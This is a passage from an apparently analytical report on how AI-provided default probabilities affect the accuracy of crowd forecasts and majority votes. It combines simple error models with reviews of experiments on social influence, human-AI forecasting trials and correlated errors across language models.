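Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting*, found the same difference between raising and lowering a forecast when planners at a retailer adjusted AI-generated forecasts. Large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate.

People in business also give one another starting numbers, as when a manager asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) studied such questions in five experiments, which involved 6,981 people according to a journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024). Including a number helped advice seekers make the impression they wanted, but they gained less from averaging the advice because the number had introduced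 a shared error into the advisers' answers.

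## What a shared starting number does to the average of a crowd

An AI default can introduce a shared error into a crowd's answers, much as the advice seekers' numbers did in Reif's experiments. Whether the average becomes less accurate depends on how much weight people give the AI's number, how accurate that number is, and how accurate their average would have been without it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

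Suppose fifty people estimate the chance of the dockworkers' strike, and each typically misses the true probability by 20 points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average typically misses by 20/√50, or 2.8 points. With 5,000 people, it would miss by 0.3 points.

Suppose all fifty have also read the same misleading article, which raises everyone's estimate by 5 points. Adding people only brings the average closer to a number that is 5 points too high. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* explains that an average benefits from weakly correlated errors, not from spread alone. It also notes that the average of many professional forecasts is often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster, as we would expect if forecasters share much of their error.

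An AI default gives everyone another error in common. If *w* is the weight on the AI's number, each person's final answer is

final = (1 − *w*) × own + *w* × AI

and the average of all the answers is

crowd average = (1 − *w*) × (average of own estimates) + *w* × AI

A larger crowd can improve the average of people's own estimates, but it does not reduce the weight *w* on the AI's error. If the AI's estimate is 10 percentage points too high and everyone gives it a weight of 0.39, this error adds 3.9 points to the crowd average, regardless of the crowd's size.

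### When the AI makes the average worse

Let *V* be the mean squared error of the crowd's unaided average, and *A* the mean squared error of the AI. If neither is too high or too low on average and their errors are unrelated, the crowd average with the AI's help has a mean squared error of

(1 − *w*)²*V* + *w*²*A*

The AI harms the crowd when this is greater than *V*:

*w*²*A* > *V* − (1 − *w*)²*V* = *w*(2 − *w*)*V*

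Dividing both sides by *w*²*V* gives

*A* / *V* > (2 − *w*) / *w*

If forecasters give the AI's number a weight of 0.5, it makes their average less accurate only when its mean squared error is more than three times that of their unaided average. At a weight of 0.39, its error has to be more than four times as large. If everyone copies the AI, the average gets worse whenever the AI is less accurate than the unaided average.

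The best weight for the crowd is *V*/(*V* + *A*), and harm begins at exactly twice that weight, so people have some room to rely on the AI too much. But each person has a good reason to use far more than the crowd's best weight. A person working alone should compare the AI's error with her own, which is usually much larger than the crowd's. When she moves toward the AI, she replaces individual noise, most of which averaging would have removed, with an error that averaging can't remove.

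*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* also explains that an AI's opinion can be overrepresented in a crowd's average because it is valuable to each expert individually. The paper proposes a way to correct the average afterwards.

### Fifty people and one AI

Suppose the fifty respondents' estimates have individual noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a shared error of 0.05, and the respondents can see an AI estimate with an error of 0.10. One person's typical error is √(0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.206, and the typical error of the unaided average is √(0.20²/50 + 0.05²) = 0.057. One person's typical error is smallest when they give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.0425/(0.0425 + 0.01), or 0.81.

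| Everyone's weight on the AI | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the crowd average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.057 |
| 0.25 (best for the crowd) | 0.157 | 0.050 |
| 0.39 | 0.132 | 0.052 |
| 0.69 | 0.094 | 0.071 |
| 0.81 (best for one person) | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If everyone uses the weight that is best for one person, individual error falls from 0.206 to 0.090, but the crowd's error rises from 0.057 to 0.082. The crowd would do best with a weight of 0.25, which reduces its error to 0.050.

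Discounting advice can therefore help keep a crowd's average accurate. At 0.39, the weight people typically give to advice, individual estimates are less accurate than they could be, but the crowd average is close to its best. If pre-filling the answer box raised the mean weight to 0.69, as in the earlier example of people who never revise, individual estimates would become more accurate but their average would become less so.

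The harm also depends on the size of the crowd. With the same errors and a weight of 0.81, the AI improves the average of nine people or fewer and worsens the average of ten or more. The AI's help outweighs its harm in a small panel because the panel's average still contains a lot of individual noise. Averaging the forecasts of fifty people already removes most of that noise.

A shared starting number improves each person's expected Brier score by about 0.034 and worsens the crowd's by about 0.003. An organisation that acts on the crowd's average should care about the crowd's loss, but the individual gain matters more when each person acts on their own answer, as doctors do.

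A better AI removes the conflict. If the AI's error is 0.03, the best weight for one person is 0.98. If everyone uses that weight, the crowd's error falls from 0.057 to 0.029, close to the 0.027 it would get from the crowd's best weight of 0.79. An AI that is at least as accurate as the unaided average can't make that average worse at any weight from 0 to 1. Even a crowd of experts may risk little accuracy by using an AI that forecasts as well as the best bots on Metaculus, but it could lose accuracy by relying heavily on a weaker AI.

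These results assume that the AI's error is unrelated to the crowd's. If the errors are correlated, as they may be when both rely on the same newspapers, the best weight for the crowd is usually lower. For example, if the correlation between the AI's error and the people's shared error is 0.5, the crowd's best weight falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the AI starts to make the crowd's average worse at a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.50. But the best weight for one person rises slightly, to 0.84. Using several AIs would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

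The model is also linear and ignores that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. If the true chance of a strike is 3%, a forecast can be 20 points too high but at most 3 points too low, so errors don't cancel and the unaided average is too high. An accurate default could help such a crowd more than the model suggests. The model also assumes that everyone puts the same weight on the AI's number, whereas real people may copy it on one question and ignore it on the next.

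If the port authority used the median instead of the mean, its forecast would equal the default whenever more than half the respondents left that number unchanged.

The problem comes from giving everyone the same number. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* instead proposes anchoring half of a crowd to a small value and half to a large one. The anchors' effects on the average cancel if one is 30 points too low and the other is 30 points too high, but not if both are too high, so whoever picks them needs some idea of the true value.

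### When people see one another's answers

Psychologists and sociologists have tested something similar by letting people see others' answers before revising their own. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no reason to agree.

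Students who saw others' answers moved much closer together, but the error of the group's combined answer hardly changed. To analyse this, Lorenz and colleagues used an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

A fall in variance doesn't have to make the crowd less accurate, because average individual error may fall by as much or more. In the port example, moving from a weight of 0 to 0.81 cuts average individual error by 0.034, from 0.0425 to 0.0081. But it cuts variance by 0.038, from 0.0392 to 0.0014, so the crowd becomes slightly less accurate.

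If the crowd's error stayed about the same in Zurich while the variance fell, individual students must have become more accurate. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that Farrell confirmed this by reanalysing the data. The word "undermine" in Lorenz's title therefore needs care, because the groups' combined answers became easier to misread but did not get worse.

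Lorenz and colleagues scored each group by how close the truth lay to the middle of its ranked answers. A group of twelve got the top score if the truth lay between its sixth and seventh answers, and lost a point for each further pair of answers needed to surround the truth. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. The students who saw others' answers also became more confident.

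The port authority could make this mistake with an AI default. If the fifty people give the default a weight of 0.81, the standard deviation of their answers falls from about 20 points to about 4, while their average typically misses by 8 points. They would seem to agree closely, but their average would be further from the truth than it was without the default.

The average barely moved in Zurich because people were shown their own group's average. When everyone moves the same share of the way toward that average, the estimates above it fall by the same total amount as the estimates below it rise, so the average stays where it was. An AI's number comes from outside the group, so it can move everyone's estimates in the same direction and shift the average.

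Rowe, Wright and McColl found that showing people statistics or arguments from their group improved accuracy, which is why *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) called Lorenz's result surprising. Becker argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

### One influential person

Becker's own experiment, first published with Brackbill and Centola in 2017, had 1,360 people estimate things such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They answered once alone and twice more after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them. In thirteen networks of forty, everyone had the same number of connections and therefore equal influence. In another thirteen, one randomly chosen person had many more connections than the rest and therefore much more influence.

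In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, individual error by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. In control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the accuracy of the mean did not change significantly.

The mean could improve because people did not all revise their estimates by the same proportion. Those who started closer to the truth revised less, even after Becker accounted for the distance between their estimates and their neighbours' average, so they had more influence on the mean.

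The same tendency could help a crowd that sees an AI default. If the least accurate people rely on the AI most, as the less experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study did, the human part of the average will come mainly from better judges. But this doesn't reduce the AI's error, which accounts for 98% of the crowd's mean squared error in the port example when everyone uses a weight of 0.81.

In the networks with one central person, the group's mean usually moved toward that person's starting estimate. The correlation between the size of the initial gap and the change in the mean was 0.92. The mean's error fell by 43% when the central person pulled it toward the truth and rose by 19% when they pulled it away. Over all the trials, the error didn't reliably fall. Becker used the right answers to sort the trials this way, so these figures wouldn't help anyone decide beforehand whether to trust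 the central person.

An AI estimate can improve a crowd's average even when it is less accurate than the crowd's own. Suppose the true chance of a strike is 40%, the respondents would have averaged 50%, and the AI's estimate is 10%. If they give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.25, their average becomes exactly 40%. An improved average on a few questions is therefore weak evidence that the AI is accurate.

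A single AI that everyone sees is much more like Becker's central person than like a member of an equal network. But Becker picked the central person at random, while an organisation can pick an AI with a good record. The central person could also revise their estimate. If the AI's number stays fixed and people return to the question several times, its influence may grow. Someone who gives it a weight of 0.39 on each of three occasions ends up with an estimate weighted 23% to her original and 77% to the AI's, although she has learned nothing new since the first occasion.

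Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that concentrated influence is sometimes an advantage. They reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in total. Their model is the same as the one for an AI default, except that the shared number comes from a member of the crowd:

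crowd average = *ω* × (one person's estimate) + (1 − *ω*) × (average of everyone's estimates)

Groups did better with evenly spread influence when people's first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, and with concentrated influence when a few estimates were far higher than the rest. A few wild guesses can dominate an average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one. In Zurich, for instance, the students' first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the right answer was 184.

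This advantage should matter less for most probabilities, because no estimate can exceed 100%. Very small probabilities are an exception. If 49 people put the chance of some disaster at one in a million and one person says 10%, the average is about 0.2%, which is about 2,000 times nearly everyone's answer. A sensible starting number could greatly improve that average if it led the one person to lower their estimate.

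### Answering one after another

Early answers can do more damage when people respond one after another. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) gave groups a series of two-choice questions. Some people could see how many earlier members of their group had chosen each answer, and others could not. The laboratory groups had 10 to 14 people, who each answered 30 questions, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020).

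People who could see earlier answers were right more often individually, but their majorities were wrong more often. Frey and van de Rijt's appendix lists the results of eight sessions for the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly on their own. Majorities were right 179 times out of 200 when people answered independently and 160 times when they saw earlier answers. If the first few people were wrong, some later people copied them, which made the wrong answer look even more popular.

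In a second experiment, with online groups of 100 people, later members eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Seeing earlier answers seemed to help on questions that most people would have gotten wrong on their own. Majorities in the large groups got these questions right 30% of the time when members could see earlier answers and 9% of the time when they couldn't. Smaller online groups showed no such benefit. Frey and van de Rijt had designed the experiments mainly to study questions that most people get right.

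An AI default doesn't by itself set off this kind of cascade, because everyone sees the same number rather than a running total. But a cascade could develop if the AI reads published forecasts and updates its number. Early respondents who copied the AI would then seem to confirm it, and the next default could move further from 50% even though no one has learned anything new.

The three experiments differ mainly in where the shared information came from. In Zurich and in Becker's equal networks, people had already answered independently, and what they saw reflected many of those answers. In Becker's centralized networks, one person's answer counted for far more than the rest. In Frey and van de Rijt's groups, a few early answers influenced all the later ones, and most people never gave an independent answer. An own-first procedure with one AI resembles Becker's centralized networks, because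 people answer independently before seeing a single dominant number. A default-first procedure also has the dominant number but lacks the independent first answers.

### When the crowd votes

Many panels vote on whether to approve something instead of averaging probabilities. In his jury theorem, published in 1785, Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to choose the right one of two options, and their votes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 51 about 93%.

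Now suppose the voters can see the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time. Each voter would improve from 60% to 85% by copying it, but if all 51 do so, the majority is right 85% of the time, down from 93%. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes this problem for opinion leaders in a democracy and concludes that "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good". Voters can safely ignore an unreliable leader, but they have reason to follow a reliable one, and then they are all wrong whenever the leader is.

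Partial copying can be enough for this to happen. Suppose each voter copies the AI with probability *π* and otherwise votes on their own judgment. When the AI is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − *π*). If *π* is greater than one in six, this probability is below one half, and the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly be wrong whenever the AI is.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that voters can listen to the same person and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, which is that one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. In Estlund's example of a violation, two voters are each right half the time, and one is always right when the other is. They are therefore both right half the time, whereas independent voters would both be right a quarter of the time.

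Voters can benefit from an AI's advice and stay independent in this sense. Suppose each voter follows the AI on 70% of the questions where it is right but on only 30% of those where it is wrong. Each voter is then right 70% of the time in both cases, so knowing that the AI was wrong doesn't help predict whether a voter was. If the voters also make their mistakes independently of one another, a majority vote of 51 of them is right more than 99% of the time.

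This requires voters who can tell when the AI is wrong. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study could do so only to a limited extent. They were right much less often when the AI was wrong. Part of that gap may be due to harder cases that both the AI and the radiologists tended to get wrong, but the gap was somewhat smaller among radiologists who recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's.

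Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) think voters are almost never independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires, even without an opinion leader, because they read the same reports and face the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the conclusion that large crowds are infallible with the more modest one that they are "fallible but better than small groups".

For example, suppose that on nine questions out of ten each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but on the tenth misleading evidence lowers the chance to 40%. The majority vote is then right 62% of the time with three voters and 84% of the time with 51. It cannot be right more than 90% of the time with any number of voters, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. An influential AI adds to those questions when it makes a mistake and removes some of them when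 it corrects a common misunderstanding.

Karge, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, apply the opinion-leader model to panels that use an AI. Each member privately picks one of several options, sees the AI's choice, and then either copies it with probability *π* or keeps their own. The option with the most votes wins. Let Δ*p* be the gap between the average member's chance of picking the right option and their chance of picking a particular wrong one. The panel still leans toward the right option when the AI backs the wrong one, provided that

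(1 − *π*) × Δ*p* > *π*

With two options and voters who are right 60% of the time, Δ*p* is 0.2, and the condition gives the same limit of one in six.

Karge and colleagues also calculate a minimum for the panel's chance of being right. In their example, fifty people choose among three options, Δ*p* is 0.3, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Without the AI, the panel is right at least 78.9% of the time. If each person has a 5% chance of copying the AI, the minimum rises to 82.7%. It is 81.8% with a 10% chance of copying and 78.2% with a 15% chance, which is lower than the minimum without the AI.

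These minimums are cautious. If all fifty people are equally good, the panel's actual chance of being right is about 98% or 99%, whether they work without the AI or each have a 5% chance of copying it. The AI can barely improve a panel this reliable, but it can make it much worse. If each person had a 50% chance of copying the AI, the panel would be right only about 80% of the time, no more often than the AI itself.

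## Evidence from forecasters who had AI help

Experiments in which people forecast real events can measure how much a crowd relies on an AI and how much the AI's errors differ from the crowd's. But few of them have scored both the crowd's forecast and its members' individual forecasts, and those that did mostly used models much weaker than today's best.

### A biased assistant and a bitcoin question

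On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the level of a US stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the bitcoin network. Each participant had a chat window with one of three AI assistants and had to send it at least one message.

Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The researchers told one to reason like a superforecaster, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened. They told the other to neglect such base rates and to be overconfident. The control group used an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

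When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the superforecasting assistant came within 20% of the truth on four questions and gave roughly half the true value on the other two. The biased assistant overestimated all six answers, by 13% to 471%.

To combine questions with different units, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

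| Error (lower is better) | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Median, six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Individuals, without bitcoin | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Median, without bitcoin | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced individual error by 24% and the biased assistant reduced it by 28%. The biased assistant also had the best median, even though it was designed to mislead.

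The bitcoin question accounts for this. Some people seem to have entered the dollar price of a bitcoin instead of the network's computing power, which is a far larger number. Answers that looked like a price were at most half as common among users of the biased assistant as in the other two groups. The averages in the table imply that the median error on this question was about 1.1 for users of the biased assistant and 2.6 in the other two groups.

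With the bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant still made individuals more accurate than the control group (0.47 against 0.67, where lower is better), but it made the median forecast less accurate (0.28 against 0.15). A shared error could explain both results, since the assistant may have kept some people from guessing wildly while pushing everyone's forecasts too high.

However, it isn't clear what the median figures measure. Schoenegger and colleagues present them as a test of each group's median forecast, but their description could also mean the median of the individual errors. If half of a group forecasts 10% too high and half forecasts 10% too low, the median error is 10%, although the median forecast may be almost exact. If the figures are median errors, the biased assistant prevented a few enormous errors but made the typical person less accurate, and its effect on the crowd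 forecast is unknown.

Even on the first reading, the trial is a weak test of an AI default. Participants had to ask for a number, and the researchers had set the models to vary their replies, so two people with the same question could get different answers, whereas a default would be the same for everyone. The forecasts were also quantities with no upper limit, so wild guesses affected the results more than they would with probabilities.

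The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how AI help compares with none. The researchers decided to try leaving out the bitcoin question after seeing the data, and that exclusion alone reversed the ranking of the medians. They describe themselves as "largely agnostic" about the effect on crowds.

The trial found no sign that less skilled forecasters gained more from the assistants, though it measured skill with only a few short questions. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and was far weaker than the systems the Forecasting Research Institute now ranks alongside superforecasters.

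### Crowds that saw a statistical forecast

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested probabilities on many more questions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran it to see whether people and statistical models could forecast better together. One entry was SAGE, the platform where Abeliuk and colleagues had estimated that forecasters gave a model's forecast a weight of 0.14.

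*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a later season, which ran from April to November 2019. In it, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions. About half the people used a separate control platform without charts or models. The researchers randomly assigned the 547 people on SAGE to three groups. The first saw charts of past data, the second also saw a model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. Model forecasts were available for 177 questions.

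SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the control platform's best. These scores add up the squared errors for every answer option, so they run from 0 to 2. The researchers calculate that about 97% of SAGE's advantage came from drawing on the people from both platforms and using a better method of combining their answers.

The comparison within SAGE is more informative about the effect of seeing an AI's forecast. Crowds who could see the model's forecast had a Brier score 6% better than crowds who could not. Adding the model's forecast directly to the crowd average improved the score by 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

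Individuals gained less consistently. People who saw the model's forecasts were slightly more accurate than those who saw only charts, but on average they were no better than people on the control platform. Only skilled forecasters clearly benefited. A half-hour of training on probabilities and when to trust a model also made people more accurate, although the trial can't show which lesson helped.

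On SAGE, the best model was more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts. The model and the crowd tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. This could explain how a crowd might benefit from a model that is no more accurate than the crowd.

SAGE was also unlikely to reveal any harm. If people still gave the model a weight of about 0.14, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would have made the crowd average worse only with a mean squared error more than 13 times that of the unaided average. In the earlier season, people's answers became more alike when they saw the model's forecast. The two seasons suggest that a crowd's answers can become more alike without becoming less accurate, at least when the crowd mostly ignores a decent model. They provide little evidence about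 a crowd that relies heavily on a number already in the answer box.

### Trials with newer models

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot that tested 78 people in Berkeley on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet real money. They worked in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 used one of four language models, ranging from a small Llama model to Gemini 3 Pro. Teammates worked together, but each entered their own probability.

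People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147, while the four models on their own averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the people with AI according to how they had used it:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The average score across all 42 people was about 0.136, which is only slightly better than the score without AI and much worse than the models achieved alone.

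The nine people who checked an existing guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. Like people in an own-first procedure, they had a view before they consulted the AI. But they chose to work that way, and people who choose differently may differ in other respects. Ming found, for instance, that the nine who reasoned back and forth scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility.

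Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those who might otherwise have copied its answers scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that discussing a forecast with an AI may help people as much as the forecast itself, but the copiers in Ming's pilot seem to have benefited from the AI's forecast rather than from discussion.

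The pilot has weaknesses besides its small size. Ming excluded one person whose Brier score was below zero, which is impossible, so the data contained an error. Teammates influenced one another, but the analysis treated them as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Ming doesn't mention trying to stop people from looking up the market price, and copying that price would have given a score of about 0.035. The paper doesn't score the average forecast of each team or of the whole crowd.

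*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared crowds of people and software agents that traded on whether published scientific findings would replicate. Overall, markets that mixed people and agents were at least as accurate as markets with only one or the other, though the results varied by field. In a mixed market, people see prices that the agents have helped to set, so the agents' estimates reach everyone. But some participants never traded, so the prices didn't reflect what they knew.

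### Do different AIs make the same mistakes?

Showing different people the estimates of different AIs would help only if the AIs made different mistakes. Spiro tested whether they do by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

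That conclusion is too strong, because of how the study measures error. A forecast's error has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − true probability) + (true probability − outcome)

The second part is luck, and it is the same for every model. Let *U* be the variance of this part and *s*² the variance of the first part, the model's own mistakes. Two models whose own mistakes are completely unrelated will still have an error correlation of

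*U* / (*U* + *s*²)

If *U* is 0.12 and each model typically misses the true probability by 20 points, the correlation is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. Two models with nothing in common could therefore look almost as similar as those in the study.

Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084, so luck can't have contributed much more than that to the variance of the models' errors, which was about 0.16. If luck's contribution, *U*, was 0.084, luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.52. Removing it leaves a correlation between the models' own mistakes that also happens to be about 0.52. If *U* was smaller, the corrected correlation is closer to 0.77.

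This correction is only approximate, partly because some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. On 27% of the questions, all three models gave the correct outcome a probability near 100%. But a correlation of 0.5 would still mean the models make many of the same mistakes. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Luck also raises the correlation between people on yes/no questions, so the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions.

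A standard formula turns the correlation into the number of independent forecasters that a group of *k* equally accurate ones is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (3 / 2.54). Spiro gives 1.3, which is the figure for an unlimited number of such models. With the corrected correlation of 0.52, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At either correlation, asking three AIs adds much less than asking three unrelated experts of the same quality.

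*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that more capable language models make more correlated errors. In forecasting, this would happen even if the models shared no mistakes. As their own mistakes shrink, more of the remaining error comes from luck in how events turn out, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always knew the true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. A rising correlation is therefore a poor warning sign of shared mistakes unless researchers first remove the part due to luck.

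One way to avoid the problem is to compare the forecasts with each other instead of with the outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 differed more, as did an open model that the researchers had trained for forecasting. This measure has a weakness too, because models can give similar forecasts simply by being accurate. The researchers also gave every model the same kind of evidence-gathering system, which may have made the forecasts more alike than they would be if the models were used in separate products.

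Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best team of five forecasts, with up to three from any one model. The winning team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They measured accuracy on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model by itself. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace them.

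The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and did not calculate margins of error, so part of Grok 4's contribution could be luck. But if the pattern holds, showing half of the port authority's respondents an estimate from GPT-5 and the other half one from Gemini 3 Pro would add little variety. A better second AI would be an accurate one whose estimates often differ from the first's.

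Other kinds of forecasting models also make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 58 models that research groups used to forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. Fourteen of them formed a cluster with an average error correlation of 0.86. Averaging the groups' forecasts improved accuracy by 34%, compared with the 97% expected if their errors had been uncorrelated and neither too high nor too low on average.

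### Has AI already moved a forecasting crowd?

In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that AI had influenced the Metaculus community's forecasts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each of 179 questions open at the time, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.

The community's forecasts tended to move toward the three models' probabilities. But they also moved toward the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news arrives, and the models' probabilities often lay in the same direction. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the way toward the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Spiro estimated that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

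The interval seems to rule out a large effect, such as forecasters moving 39% of the way toward the AI's number, as people typically do with advice. But the study's probabilities came from models that Spiro consulted in 2025, and ChatGPT could have given forecasters quite different numbers in early 2023. Few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT by the second reading, only about two months after its launch. Those who tried it had little reason to rely on it, since even the best 2025 model had a Brier score of 0.161 on all 568 questions, nearly twice the community's.

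Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts. But each question has only one community forecast, so this variance measures differences between questions and can't show whether individual forecasters came to agree more.

A third study compared the subject areas in which people and the models tended to be wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the community overestimated the chance of events in much the same areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. After the release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had picked up human biases from their training text.

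Five subject areas are too few to establish this. After the launch, for example, there were only six questions on health and eight on technology. Luck could also explain part of the early resemblance. If fewer technological breakthroughs happened than anyone expected, both the community and the models would look too optimistic about technology. The models' averages appear to combine both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one. If so, the models' errors share more outcomes with the early human errors than with the later ones.

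### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some forecasters to start from a pre-filled AI probability and others to record their own first, then scored each group's average. SAGE showed people the model's forecast before they answered, but on a chart rather than as a pre-filled answer, and it had no group that recorded their own forecasts first. Schoenegger and Ming let people decide when to consult the AI.

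*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some evidence about the half of such a trial in which people answer first, although its questions weren't forecasts. People gave a probability before and after interacting with a language model. The average probability they assigned to the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81, or 60% of the remaining distance to certainty. The average probability they assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75, and seeing the model's arguments made no significant difference to that gain. Recording a first answer evidently doesn't stop people from changing it substantially. These figures describe individuals, though, and the accuracy of their averaged answers could have improved by more or less.

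A trial that scored the crowd would need a surprising number of questions. In the port example, the crowd's expected Brier score is only about 0.003 worse when everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.81 than when everyone ignores it. Meanwhile, luck makes the difference between the two crowds' scores vary by about 0.07 from one question to the next, if the events are fairly uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

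(2.8 × 0.073 / 0.0034)² ≈ 3,600 questions

SAGE had model forecasts for only 177 of its 398 questions, so it could easily have missed a loss of this size.

If researchers knew the true probabilities, they could score the crowds against those instead of the outcomes, and about 75 questions would be enough. The price in a busy prediction market when people answer might be a good substitute, if neither the people nor the AI has seen it.

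## The case for collecting human and AI judgments separately

The port authority could ask its fifty respondents for their own probabilities without showing them the AI's, then combine the human and AI estimates using a rule chosen beforehand. Respondents would not need to judge how good the AI is or how much of its evidence they have already used, and nobody could submit the AI's estimate to save time. An own-first procedure also records unaided judgments, but each person then decides how far to revise them. People who favour full separation would use the rule to set how much the AI's estimate changes the result.

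### A second person instead of advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for yes-or-no decisions called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also judging the case without the AI's help. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

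Berger and colleagues compared the tree with giving one person the AI's advice. They used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists judging skin lesions or doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies. Others were members of the public judging deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews or the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree by taking people's unaided answers and trying every pairing of a first person with a tie-breaker.

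The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. When the AI explained its advice, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and roughly tied in two. It was less accurate in the other three, which all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

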